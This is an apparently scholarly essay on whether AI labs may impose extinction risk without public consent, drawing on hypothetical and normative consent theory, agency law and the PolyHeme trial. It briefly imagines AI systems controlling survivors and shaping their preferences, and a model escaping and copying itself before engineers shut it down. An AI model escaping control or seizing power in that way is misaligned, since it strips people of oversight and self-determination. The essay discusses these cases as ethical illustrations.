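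People who don't yet exist raise a different difficulty. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008), Martin Gunderson considers whether altering genes that later generations will inherit is wrong because those generations haven't consented. He thinks the question is confused. A person who doesn't exist can't give consent now, and for the same reason it makes no sense to say she is withholding it.

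Gunderson argues that someone not yet born can't permit the risk by consenting after her birth, because consent has to come before an act in order to permit it. If a thief takes your bicycle and you later decide you don't mind, you have only forgiven him, and he has still stolen it. We also can't rely on what future people would accept, because we can't predict their values well, and a proxy can stand in for a patient only by knowing what that patient would have wanted.

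Gunderson also doesn't think we can presume their consent to things that seem useful to anyone, such as intelligence or a good memory. Jürgen Habermas pointed out that a strong memory can be a curse for someone who needs to forget. The same doubt applies to very long lives. Most people would probably welcome them, but someone born into a world where nobody retired or died of old age might not.

By this argument, a lab can't claim that future people consent to the risk because they will one day be grateful, but its critics also can't object simply that future people haven't consented. As Gunderson points out, that objection would also rule out preventing a child from being born with Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease.

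We can have duties to future people without requiring their consent. Someone who buries a bomb timed to explode in 150 years wrongs its victims, even though none of them was alive to refuse. Extinction is harder to describe as a wrong to future people, because it leaves no future victims. It also complicates the veil of ignorance. If the chooser might be anyone who will ever live, then who she might be depends on whether humanity survives, and it is unclear whether the possibilities should include people who will never be born if the gamble fails.

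Gunderson would replace consent with respect for moral agency, the ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. He thinks we should act so that future generations have this ability, whatever they turn out to value. It is unclear what his principle implies about a catastrophe that nobody survives. But it counts against one in which AI systems permanently control the survivors, if that control takes away their ability to judge and act for themselves, however comfortable they are.

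## If people would agree, does that count as permission?

Suppose a lab could predict people's choices well enough to know that every adult who understood the gamble would accept it, and had good grounds for thinking that children would accept it too once they grew up. According to step 5 of the argument from mission, the lab may then impose the risk, even though it hasn't asked anyone.

### A contract nobody made

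Rawls argued for his principles of justice by claiming that people would choose them behind the veil of ignorance. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was willing to assume that they would, but asked why this should matter to real people, who have never made that choice. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". If two neighbours sign a contract, their signatures are a reason to hold them to it, even if one of them has misjudged his own interests. There is no such reason if they merely would have signed.

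He gives the example of a man who doesn't know the value of a painting he owns. On Monday the man would have sold it for $100, but nobody offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. On Wednesday a buyer can't fairly ask a court to make him sell it for $100 on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

A lab's defender could object that this example is too easy, because Dworkin's imaginary seller knows less than the real one, whereas the people in step 4 know more than real people do. But the visitor would still need the owner's permission if the imaginary owner knew more. Suppose the owner thinks his painting is by a famous artist, and he refuses $100 from a visitor who simply likes it. It is actually a copy worth $20, and he would take the money at once if he knew that. The visitor still may not take the painting and leave $100. He can tell the owner that it is a copy and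 make the offer again.

Dworkin uses a poker game to explain why we so often tell people that they would have agreed. Two players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might say that the second would have accepted this solution if they had discussed the problem before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of arguing that the solution is fair, and that only someone with a winning hand would deny it. If the second player could show that the solution was unfair, the first could not fall back on the claim that he would have agreed to it.

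Suppose a lab tells a woman that she would agree to the gamble, perhaps because it offers her a good chance of living for centuries. That chance is a reason for her to say yes, but it doesn't automatically entitle the lab to proceed without her consent. Similarly, a much higher salary can be an excellent reason to change jobs, but a recruiter still may not submit your resignation for you.

Dworkin also points out that whether a bet is in your interest depends on what you know when you make it. Before a race, it may make sense to sell your ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid, but that doesn't entitle someone to take it from you at that price when the horse is about to win. Estimates of AI risk also change. If people would accept a launch in March, when the danger seems to be 5%, the lab can't rely on that in June, after tests have raised the estimate to 20%. In a real agreement,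 people could have required the lab to ask them again if the estimate rose, whereas the lab alone sets the conditions of an agreement it imagines.

Dworkin allows one kind of exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think that he would accept a blood transfusion. This helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later condemns the doctor after converting to a religion that forbids transfusions. He lost nothing by not being asked, since he would have said yes at the time.

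### Why the unconscious patient is different

The philosopher David Enoch thinks such cases show when hypothetical consent matters and when it doesn't. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he takes Dworkin's complaint seriously. Imaginary water does nothing for a thirsty person, so it is puzzling how imaginary consent could help justify what a doctor does. Hypothetical consent may also seem unnecessary. If a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

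But Enoch asks us to compare two unconscious patients who both need blood. One would happily agree to a transfusion, while the other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it. Survival would be equally good for both, and neither has said anything. There still seems to be a moral difference between treating the first patient and treating the second, even if it isn't always large enough to settle what the doctor should do. The natural way to describe that difference is that only the first patient would have consented.

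Enoch borrows an idea from the philosophy of science to show that consent isn't redundant here. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A botanist explaining how a substance got into a plant's roots may only need to know that it dissolves, not which structure makes it dissolve. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, because she loves her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't have to know her reason, because what matters to him is that she would have agreed.

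This defence works less well for claims about what people would accept if they were rational. Someone who claims that a rational citizen would accept the government's authority is already claiming that there are good reasons to accept it, so he might as well give them. Enoch notes that the problem mostly disappears if being rational means only pursuing one's own goals effectively, whatever they are.

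Estlund makes a related distinction in *Normative Consent and Authority* (2018). A surgeon has an unconscious patient who both sings and plays the saxophone. She can remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist, or leave a disease that will make him unable to sing. She should find out which he cares about more. He would have decided on the same basis, so her answer has some connection to his will. In contrast, when Rawls works out what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, he also decides what they want, so his answer reveals little about the will of any real person.

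To claim that a particular woman would accept the gamble, a lab would have to know a good deal about her. It could instead claim that any rational person would accept a 10% risk for a chance of 1,400 years, but then it would be assuming that everyone values those years highly and predicting the choices of imaginary people.

Enoch next asks why actual consent matters, because a substitute is only useful if it serves the same purpose. He finds two purposes and illustrates one with a new patient, a man terrified of needles. If he were awake, he would refuse the transfusion, just as the Christian Scientist would. But he thinks of his fear as something that happens to him and would love to be rid of it, while the Christian Scientist endorses her faith and sees it as part of who she is. In terms Enoch takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the man has a desire he doesn't want to have, whereas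 she wants to keep hers.

Once the frightened man has passed out, the doctor can give him blood with a fairly clear conscience, but giving it to the unconscious Christian Scientist still goes against the commitments she has built her life on. The value at stake is nonalienation, or living in accord with one's own deep commitments. It depends on what is decided rather than who decides, so other people can sometimes respect it by working out what the person would agree to.

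The other value is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own life. Enoch imagines his daughter holding on to the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He is grateful for her concern, but he tells her that he knows the risks and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she wrongs him, because how much salt he eats is up to him. This is true even though she isn't alienating him from his deep commitments, which have nothing to do with salt. Once he has decided, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently after reading a textbook on heart disease.

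Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when it is sovereignty. An unconscious patient can't have the final say, and someone has to decide before she wakes up. But the doctor can still avoid treating her in a way she would reject.

### People who are awake

Most of the adults a lab puts at risk are conscious and able to answer, so both values are at stake. The lab would have trouble serving even the one that hypothetical consent can serve.

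Some people's objections to superintelligence may be like the fear of needles. A man might feel a vague dread of new technology and wish he didn't, when what he really wants is to see his grandchildren grow up. Other objections are deeply held. Someone might have lived for decades by the belief that human beings should never create their own successors, or that a life ought to end. Nobody could sort eight billion people into these two groups, and some people fit neither. Enoch admits he doesn't know how to treat an unconscious Christian Scientist who, if conscious, would have lost his nerve and accepted a transfusion. A lab would face the same problem with a woman who sincerely thinks nobody should live for 1,000 years but would take the medicine if she were dying.

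Even if a lab knew everyone's deepest commitments, it would not have given anyone a say. Enoch imagines a dictator who governs as his subjects' deep commitments require. He thinks this would count in the dictator's favour, but that the country would still be a dictatorship. He therefore calls it "hopeless" to base a government's legitimate authority on hypothetical consent. If hypothetical consent can't give a government authority over people, it is hard to see how it could give a company the right to risk their lives.

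The defender's best answer is that no single person can have the final say over a risk that everyone shares. Häggström accepts this, so he asks for collective consent through elections rather than a veto for each person. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) distinguishes a person's own consent from impersonal kinds, such as the consent of a majority of her fellow citizens. A woman who votes against a project and loses has at least taken part in the decision, but she has no part in it if the vote is only imagined. Similarly, if a government cancels an election, reliable polls showing that the opposition would have won don't entitle the opposition to take office.

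The defender could add that we put each other at risk all the time without asking, for example by driving near pedestrians. But the danger from one careful driver is tiny, most pedestrians also benefit from cars, and they can vote for politicians who will lower the speed limit. A driver who wanted to try out a fuel that had a 1% chance of blowing up the town would have to ask someone first.

People can also be willing to agree to something and still object when others assume their agreement. Enoch credits the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil with the example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent it if you borrowed the book without asking. Plenty of people might feel the same way about AI. Someone could vote for a project with a 2% risk of catastrophe and still be furious to learn that a company had run the same risk without a vote.

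A lab that appeals to hypothetical consent has to consider both whether people would agree to the gamble if asked and whether they would agree to the lab going ahead without asking. They might accept the first but not the second. Enoch makes a similar point about sex. Even if a woman's better-informed self would have said yes, that self would also want other people to respect the no she actually said.

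Hypothetical consent may still count in a lab's favor. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. If boxing is immoral, a boxer who punches a consenting opponent acts wrongly, but less wrongly than if he had punched a stranger in the street. Hypothetical consent might sometimes have a similar but weaker effect. A lab that risks people's lives for something they deeply want may wrong them less than one that risks their lives for something they would hate.

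### A useful business and its unwilling customers

The defender might now give up on consent and appeal directly to the benefits. Political philosophers have long had a similar argument about states. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), A. John Simmons warns against confusing a state's justification with its legitimacy. Justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and leaves people better off than they would be without any state. A state's legitimacy is its right to impose duties on a particular person and make him carry them out. Simmons follows John Locke in thinking that this right depends on the state's actual dealings with that person, above all on whether he has consented.

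Simmons explains this with the example of an insurance company, which may be efficient, charitable and very useful to its customers. These are good reasons for the company to exist, but they don't give it the right to make you a customer and send you a bill. Doing you a favour you never asked for doesn't give it that right either.

Some organizations can't survive unless unwilling people take part. Simmons argues on Locke's behalf that this doesn't excuse them from asking for consent. If a business would collapse without forced customers, it has no right to use force to keep itself going. Superintelligence is an extreme case, because nobody can launch it without exposing people who haven't volunteered to the risk. On this view, that is a reason to doubt that a company may launch it at all.

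The comparison with states isn't exact, because a state gives people orders, whereas a lab only exposes them to danger. So the lab may not need a right to be obeyed, and some philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean only moral permission to act. But the lab would still need permission to risk people's lives, which is worse than sending them an unwanted bill. Simmons thinks we all have a natural duty not to harm others directly, with or without a state. If being useful doesn't entitle a company to your money, it would be strange if it entitled the company to risk your life.

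The main view Simmons argues against comes from Kant, who thought that nobody's rights were secure without a state. On this view, anyone who refuses to join one wrongs his neighbours by leaving their rights insecure, so they may require him to live under common laws whether he consents or not. A defender of the labs could similarly argue that nobody is safe from disease and ageing without superintelligence, so nobody may refuse to share the risk of building it.

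Simmons replies that Kant leaves a gap in his argument. Even if everyone ought to live under some state, it doesn't follow that anyone owes obedience to the particular state that claims them. Kant's followers can try to fill the gap by pointing out that people who live side by side need the same courts, like the two farmers with the disputed boundary. The labs have a harder time filling theirs, because humanity's need for new medicine, however great, is no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a public project, and it doesn't settle whether to launch this year or in twenty years.

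### Being right and being in charge

Unlike Simmons, Estlund thinks people can come under authority without consenting to it. But he insists that nobody gains authority just by knowing best. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy". Even if a person is right about what everyone should do, the others can still ask what puts her in charge. For example, a grandmaster watching two beginners play chess may see the winning move at once, but she mustn't reach over and play it.

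One of Estlund's reasons is that people disagree about who the experts are. He thinks political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) calls the general acceptability requirement. Some claims to expertise would meet this requirement more easily than others. Almost everyone accepts that pilots know how to fly, but well-informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether lab leaders are good judges of the danger.

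A mission to benefit humanity makes the fallacy more tempting, since a lab that knows a lot and means well seems fit to be in charge. An emergency makes it more tempting still. Maring's *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* begins with a familiar scene from zombie apocalypse films. A group faces a problem too big for any one of them, and a capable woman seizes control and starts giving orders. The others ought to do as she says because she is telling them to do the right things. Maring denies that this gives her authority, and argues that being the person best able to achieve something important is never enough. If she tells the others to barricade the door, they should do it because the zombies are coming, and they would have the same duty if a child had suggested it.

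### When it is wrong to refuse

Estlund's own theory of authority is normative consent, which section 1 introduced with the example of the passer-by and her phone. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), he starts by observing that many obligations "simply befall us". If someone near you needs help, you may have to give it even though you never agreed to. He then asks why obligations to follow another person's instructions should be any different.

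In his later chapter, Estlund points to an imbalance in the usual view of consent. On that view, consent counts only if it meets certain standards, so a signature given at gunpoint has no force, but a refusal always counts, however bad the reason. He suggests that refusal could have standards too. If it is wrong for a person to refuse, his refusal may be void, which leaves him in the position he would have been in if he had agreed.

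Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant organizing help for the injured tells Joe, a passenger who can help, to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks that Joe ought to have accepted her instructions, and that he can't escape her authority by wrongly refusing it. Estlund infers her authority from Joe's duty to agree, not from her knowledge of first aid, so he doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy.

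This theory looks much more useful to a lab than Enoch's, because it applies to people who are awake and say no. It might not even require the lab to ask them. One could object that Joe hasn't wrongly refused anything if the attendant never asked him. Estlund answers that if Joe's refusal would have been void, asking would only have let him choose between two answers with the same effect.

A lab might apply it to the case of a 35-year-old woman with motor neurone disease, whose doctors expect her to die within a few years. No existing treatment can save her, but a superintelligence might. Her healthy neighbour would prefer to leave things as they are. If the neighbour could save her by giving up an afternoon, it would plainly be wrong to refuse. The lab is asking for much more than an afternoon, but it is also offering the neighbour a chance of a far longer life. The neighbour's refusal would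 also deprive other sick people of their chance and leave future generations to suffer from diseases they could have escaped. The lab could then argue that if it is wrong for the neighbour and everyone else in her position to refuse, their refusals are void, and it may treat them all as if they had agreed.

This is a better argument than telling the neighbour that she would agree if she were better informed. It explains why the lab need not stop when she says no. It also suits a mission to help humanity, because it rests on what people owe each other as well as on what is good for them.

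Its weakest point is the claim that the neighbour has a duty to accept the risk. Joe only has to spend an hour fetching blankets and holding bandages, so giving a kidney to a stranger is a closer comparison. People die waiting for a kidney, and the operation kills far fewer than one donor in a thousand, but most of us still think a healthy person may keep both of hers. The lab leaders put the danger from AI at forty in a thousand or more, and the neighbour would be accepting that danger for her children as well. If she refuses because she doesn't want her son to die, it is very hard to call that wrong.

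The defender could reply that a kidney donor gets nothing in return, while the neighbour might get centuries of life. But this only shows that her refusal may be foolish. For Estlund's argument to work, her refusal must wrong somebody else, and people don't wrong a sick stranger by turning down a benefit for themselves.

The appeal to future generations helps less than it seems. The neighbour can refuse this launch and still support a safer one in twenty years, and later generations would lose little from the delay. She could also be refusing partly to make sure that there are later generations.

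Even if the neighbour were wrong to refuse, the lab might still have to respect her answer. Estlund discusses a man whose dog has settled in someone else's yard. The man asks to go in and fetch it, and the yard's owner says no just to frustrate him. The owner is wrong to refuse, but if the dog is safe and will soon come out by itself, the man may still have to stay outside. The point is clearer with sex, where someone who withdraws consent out of spite may be acting badly, but the other person must still stop.

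Estlund suggests that people have a weightier interest in controlling what others may do to them than in avoiding a duty to follow instructions. He admits that he hasn't explained exactly when a wrongful refusal still blocks an action, or why, and it may not block small impositions. You may well be entitled to grab the passer-by's phone to call an ambulance. But the flight attendant couldn't take Joe's blood by force, even if he was wrong to refuse it to an injured child. A lab would be exposing the neighbour to a risk of death rather than giving her instructions, and a refusal can block that kind of imposition even when the refusal is wrong.

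Another objection applies to normative consent in general. In a 2009 article on Estlund's theory, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued that the imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. In the neighbour's case, her refusal would be wrong because of the sick woman's need, the size of the risk, and the lack of a safer way to help. Whether the lab is justified in going ahead depends on whether these facts are strong enough, and adding that she ought to have agreed doesn't make them stronger. Enoch, who cites Sreenivasan, thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection. A doctor can ask whether a patient would agree without asking whether she has good reasons, but has to look at the reasons to work out whether refusing would be wrong.

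Estlund replies that a reason can add to an explanation even though it rests on further reasons. Normally, the passer-by's refusal would settle whether you may use her phone. Learning that her refusal has lost its usual force because it was wrong adds to our understanding, even if we can explain why it was wrong by pointing to the man lying in the street.

This seems to be a fair defence of the theory, but it helps the labs very little. Before a lab can tell the neighbour that her refusal is void, it has to convince her that she would be wrong to refuse, which takes the whole argument about the danger, the benefits and the alternatives. If that argument convinces her, she will agree and the lab won't need normative consent. Otherwise, telling her that she already counts as having agreed won't change her mind.

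The word "consent" may also mislead her. Estlund describes the distinctive part of his theory as "anti-voluntarist" because it picks out choices that have no moral effect. In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) argues that theories of this kind keep too few of the virtues of real consent to show that people must obey the state. A lab that told the public "you have normatively consented" would mean that their refusal doesn't count. Saying that directly would be more honest and would let the public judge the actual claim.

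### "They will thank us later"

A lab could hope that people will actually agree afterwards, instead of relying on imagined agreement. If superintelligence cured cancer and ageing, billions of people would probably be glad that someone had built it. As Gunderson argued about future generations, agreement after the event can forgive an act but can't have permitted it. But the law sometimes lets people authorize an act retroactively, which lawyers call ratification. If an assistant orders a van in her employer's name without his permission and he decides to keep the order, it binds him as though he had authorized it from the start.

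The employer's approval counts only because he could have refused. He is entitled to know the important facts about the order, and if he doesn't want the van, the dealer can't hold him to the purchase. The survivors of a superintelligence launch could not undo it. Even those who hated the result would have to live with it, so the survivors' approval would be closer to accepting what they can't change than to ratifying it.

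People can also be glad about a result without approving of the decision. Imagine a man who takes his sister's savings to a casino without telling her, bets them all on red, and doubles them. She may be delighted with the money and still think he had no right to bet her savings. Enoch draws the same distinction in his medical examples. The man who is afraid of needles may be glad afterwards that the doctor gave him blood. The Christian Scientist might be glad too, if her faith forbids her to accept blood but doesn't treat having received it as a bad thing. Enoch thinks it was still morally worse to treat her, so later gladness can't explain the difference between the two cases. Dworkin's religious convert supports the same conclusion. If the patient's anger after his conversion doesn't show that the doctor acted wrongly, his gratitude wouldn't have shown that the doctor acted rightly.

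Gratitude is an even worse guide when failure would kill everyone. Imagine a hundred planets, on each of which a lab launches superintelligence with a 30% risk of extinction. About seventy planets survive, and nearly everyone on them is grateful. If the risk were 90%, only about ten would survive, but a survey of everyone alive would still show overwhelming approval. So a lab can predict that any survivors will thank it, however reckless it is, because if it fails, nobody will be left to complain.

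If the casino gambler loses, his sister can shout at him, sue him, and keep her savings somewhere else in future. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, hold an inquiry or vote. We usually accept that some people will act first and answer for it later, because knowing they will have to answer makes them more careful. With a risk of extinction, people can hold the lab to account only before it acts.

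A catastrophe that left people alive but under the control of AI systems would raise a different problem, because the survivors might really be content. Simmons criticizes theories that base a government's right to rule on its subjects' loyalty. On such a theory, a government could strengthen its right by indoctrinating its subjects. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice played a certain kind of role in producing it. If AI systems had taken power and then shaped what people wanted, people's gratitude would reflect that influence and would be very weak evidence about whether the launch was permissible.

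Not all later gratitude is suspect in this way. Parents who take a screaming child to the dentist often tell themselves that she will thank them one day, and they are usually right. Her future gratitude is a good sign that the visit is in her interest, but the parents are entitled to take her because they already have authority over her. A stranger who expected the same gratitude would have no right to take her.

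### What imagined agreement is good for

The dentist example suggests that one proper use of hypothetical consent is as evidence. Enoch compares it to a Christian who asks what Jesus would do. She may think that imagining his choice is a good way to find out what is right, without believing that an act is right because he would do it. Similarly, a lab might learn about people's interests by working out what they would accept. If it had good reason to think that most well-informed people would accept a 1% risk of extinction but not a 5% risk, that would be evidence about step 3 that Bostrom's formulas can't provide.

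Imagined agreement can also test whether a plan is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's imaginary choice as a perspective we can adopt when we think about justice. Someone can find this perspective useful without believing that it binds anyone by contract. Dworkin's poker players could use it by asking what they would have agreed to before they saw their cards.

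A lab's founder is in an unusually advantageous position. She could ask whether she would accept a rule that let any company run a 10% risk of extinction if she didn't know whether she would be the company's owner or a farmer in Malawi who had never heard of it. If her answer is no, she should suspect that her own stake is affecting her judgment. If it is yes, the rule may be fair, but she still needs permission to act on it, just as a landlord who drafts a fair lease still needs the tenant to sign.

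Finally, what people would agree to can break a tie when someone has to act and can't ask. The surgeon with the unconscious saxophonist has a medical case for either choice, so she should go by what he would prefer. Similarly, suppose engineers at a lab discover that a model has escaped and is copying itself, and they can stop it only by shutting down a cloud service that shops and offices rely on. They have no time to consult the customers, and either choice will hurt people. They can reasonably ask which harm the customers would rather accept. They couldn't reason this way about a launch planned for the following spring, because they would have months to ask.

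## When may someone act for another without asking?

The engineers who shut down a cloud service to stop an escaped model would be acting for customers they had no time to consult. Doctors, neighbours, medical researchers and judges sometimes also have to act for someone without asking, and legal rules govern when they may. These rules are the best precedents for step 5 of the argument from mission, because under them a judgment about what somebody would want can help make an act lawful. A lab that wants to rely on them has to meet their conditions.

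### Emergency treatment

A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without her consent if she is in serious danger, the treatment can't wait until she wakes, and nobody with authority to decide for her can be reached. This is the usual legal rule for a case like Enoch's unconscious patient, and it covers only urgent treatment. Even if another pregnancy would be risky, a surgeon repairing a woman's ruptured spleen may not also sterilize her, since she can decide about that later. Once she can answer, the surgeon has to explain what he did and ask before he does anything more.

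A doctor may not treat a patient without asking if he knows that she has refused the treatment. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian case, a Jehovah's Witness called Georgette Malette was badly hurt in a car accident in June 1979. Dr Shulman decided that she would die without blood and gave her transfusions, although he knew that she carried a card refusing them under any circumstances. She survived, sued him and received $20,000 for mental distress. The Ontario Court of Appeal held him liable for battery, which is touching someone without permission, even though he may well have been right about the medicine.

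Doctors in Spain first asked a judge, and that also went wrong. In 2017 Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, registered an advance directive refusing blood even if her life was in danger, according to the legal summary of the European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). She would accept any treatment that didn't involve blood. A year later she needed emergency surgery in Madrid. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses, emergency surgery and blood products* (2024), three doctors there understood that she had verbally refused "all types of treatment" and asked a duty judge for permission to give her blood if necessary. The judge consulted a prosecutor and agreed.

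The European judges found that Spain had violated her rights. According to the court's notice, *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the process behind the judge's permission suffered from "the omission of essential information" about the wishes she had put on record. Religion Clause's *European Court Says Spain Violated Rights of Jehovah's Witness* (2024) includes a passage in which the European judges fully accepted that the hospital staff wanted only to treat her effectively. But neither the doctors' good motives nor the judge's approval could make up for the missing information.

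### An absent neighbour's affairs

A rule that goes back to Roman law covers a neighbour who uses a spare key to enter a flat and turn off a tap while the tenant is abroad. Lawyers call it *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. Under section 677 of the German Civil Code (*Agency without specific authorisation*), she must act as the tenant's interests require, in view of his actual or presumed will. Later sections add that she must tell him as soon as she can, wait for his decision unless waiting is dangerous, and account for any money she handles. If she acted in his interest and as he would have wanted, he must repay her expenses.

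Someone who acts for another person without asking is liable under section 678 for any damage that follows, even if she was careful, if she should have realized that he would object. For example, a man tells his neighbour that he will never cut down his old cherry tree. While he is away, she decides that it might fall and hires a competent tree surgeon to remove it. A freak gust drops the trunk on the man's greenhouse. She has to pay for the greenhouse because she should have known that he didn't want the tree removed.

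German law makes an exception that resembles Estlund's normative consent. Under section 679, an owner's objection doesn't count if the public interest requires him to perform a legal duty and he won't do so in time. If his garden wall is about to collapse onto the pavement, a neighbour may prop it up even if the owner objects. A lab can't use this exception to dismiss the public's objections as a failure to do something that everyone needs. The owner already has a legal duty to keep his wall safe, but nobody has a legal duty to accept a risk of death so that strangers can get better medicine.

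The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009), a non-binding model code by European scholars, contains a more detailed version. Its rules on "benevolent intervention" cover people who act mainly to benefit someone else. An intervener needs a reasonable ground for acting, and she lacks one if she passes up a reasonable opportunity to find out what the other person wants, or if she knows or should know that the intervention is against his wishes. While acting, she must, as far as possible, inform him and seek his consent to further steps. Afterwards she must report to him and hand over whatever she obtained.

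So if the neighbour has the tenant's phone number and ten minutes to spare, she has to ring him. Correctly predicting his answer wouldn't justify acting without asking. A lab using step 5, by contrast, appeals to what people would say whether or not it could have asked them.

### A blood substitute in the ambulance

Launching a new technology is much more like treating a patient with an unproven product to learn whether it works than like closing a tap. In the United States, medical researchers must normally get informed consent from each subject. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, created an exception for emergencies, 21 CFR 50.24, which the agency's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) describes as "narrow."

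Each hospital that takes part needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people. On the text in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the board may waive consent only with the agreement of a doctor who isn't involved in the study, and only if it finds that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need the study to find out what is safe and effective;
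- the patients are too ill to consent, treatment must start before researchers could get consent from their legal representatives, and nobody can reasonably identify the patients in advance;
- taking part could directly benefit the patients themselves, on the evidence of animal and other earlier studies, and the risks are reasonable compared with those of their condition and its usual treatment;
- researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
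- researchers will try to reach a legal representative while the treatment could still work or, failing that, a relative who can object;
- researchers will consult representatives of the communities that the patients will come from, and publish the study's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts;
- an independent committee will monitor the data.

The researchers must also file a separate application with the FDA. Afterwards, they must tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as possible, let them leave it without penalty, and publish the results. If a board rejects the study because it doesn't meet the conditions, the company behind it must tell the FDA and the other boards considering it, so the company can't quietly take the study to a more lenient hospital.

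The most widely publicized trial under this rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human hemoglobin. Ambulances didn't carry blood because it spoils quickly and must match the patient's type. Paramedics gave bleeding patients salt water instead, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. PolyHeme carries oxygen, works with any blood type and keeps for more than a year. CBS News' *Substitute Blood, Without Consent* quotes supporters who hoped it could save many of the nearly 100,000 Americans who bled to death from injuries each year.

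Patients in the ambulance received either PolyHeme or salt water, chosen at random. In hospital, the salt water group received blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group continued to receive PolyHeme instead, up to six units in the first 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent once patients arrived, but patients stayed in the study unless someone withdrew them.

People who didn't want to take part could ask for a bracelet printed with "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study", and had to wear it in case they were injured. The rule doesn't require an opt-out bracelet, one of the trial's staff told Relias Media's *Ethical questions raised by emergency blood trial*. Most of the people the staff met seem to have liked the study. In Berwyn, Illinois, 57 residents heard a presentation at a health fair, and only one objected on a response form. Duke Health reported that most people who came to its public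 meetings in Durham, North Carolina, approved.

Very few people came, though. Goodman (2004), in *Nonconsensual science*, reports that staff at Loyola University's hospital near Chicago took more than 20 steps to reach the public, including information packs in churches, a website and two-hour meetings. On average, between zero and five people turned up. *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release*, a Bioethics Today piece critical of the trial, reported that its author's group had telephoned more than 10,000 residents of the Albany area and found that almost none had heard of it; the approval came from the few who had.

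In the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Questions FDA’s Sanction of Blood Substitute Study Without Patient Consent* (2006), Senator Charles Grassley asked why Americans should have to wear a bracelet at all times to stay out of a medical experiment. Richard Gamelli, who led the study at Loyola, had already defended it to CBS News, saying that rescuers don't ask whether you want them to pull you out of your car, and that "we kind of have a social contract to do the right thing already". This explains well why rescuers may give proven treatment. Grassley answered that people who want doctors to save their lives don't therefore expect to become subjects of an experiment.

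Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, bioethicists who supported research without consent, made a more precise objection in an open letter that Grassley (2006) sent to the FDA. They accepted the ambulance phase, because salt water can't correct severe blood loss and PolyHeme was worth trying even on a patient who couldn't consent. But the hospital had blood, the standard treatment. They argued that the waiver should have ended as soon as suitable blood was available, and that doctors then needed actual consent to give PolyHeme instead.

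Supporters of the design could point out that blood is imperfect too, since researchers suspected that transfusions contributed to organ failure. The three bioethicists replied that "unsatisfactory" must mean more than imperfect. Every treatment has risks, so otherwise the exception would cover almost any patient.

They also asked who the hospital phase was meant to help. Patients usually reached hospital in less than an hour, but the 12 hours on PolyHeme simulated the situation of a wounded soldier who couldn't be evacuated. If the longer treatment carried extra risk, civilians in cities such as Chicago would bear it mainly for the benefit of soldiers overseas. The letter described helping soldiers as an excellent aim, but not a reason to skip the civilians' consent.

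The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 trauma centres. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in the main analysis, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died after 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the other group. Based on Duke Health's figures for group size, that is 47 deaths among 350 patients and 35 among 364, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Moore and colleagues, who included Northfield's chief executive, judged that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when blood was needed but unavailable. But according to Northfield Laboratories' *Northfield Receives Complete Response Letter for PolyHeme BLA* (2009), the FDA found that the trial had missed its main goal, that patients on PolyHeme had a higher risk of serious side effects, and that the balance of risk and benefit was unfavourable.

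The argument about consent doesn't depend on these results. Even if PolyHeme had saved lives, the patients in hospital would still have gone without blood for an experiment they had not agreed to join.

For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues telephoned trauma patients who had been enrolled without consent in a later trial of plasma given during air transport, along with their relatives. Of the 93 people who answered, 90% were glad about the enrolment. None had known about the opt-out, and about 9% would have used it.

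That is encouraging for emergency researchers, although the 93 interviews covered only 70 of the 169 enrolments at the Pittsburgh site, and only nine were with relatives of patients who had died. People's approval also depended on how the trial turned out. Before learning the result, 88% agreed with the decision to enrol them or their relative without consent. The figure rose to 95% when they heard that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it hadn't. At least some of them were judging the decision by its outcome, which nobody knew when the patients were enrolled.

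### Consenting for a child's trust

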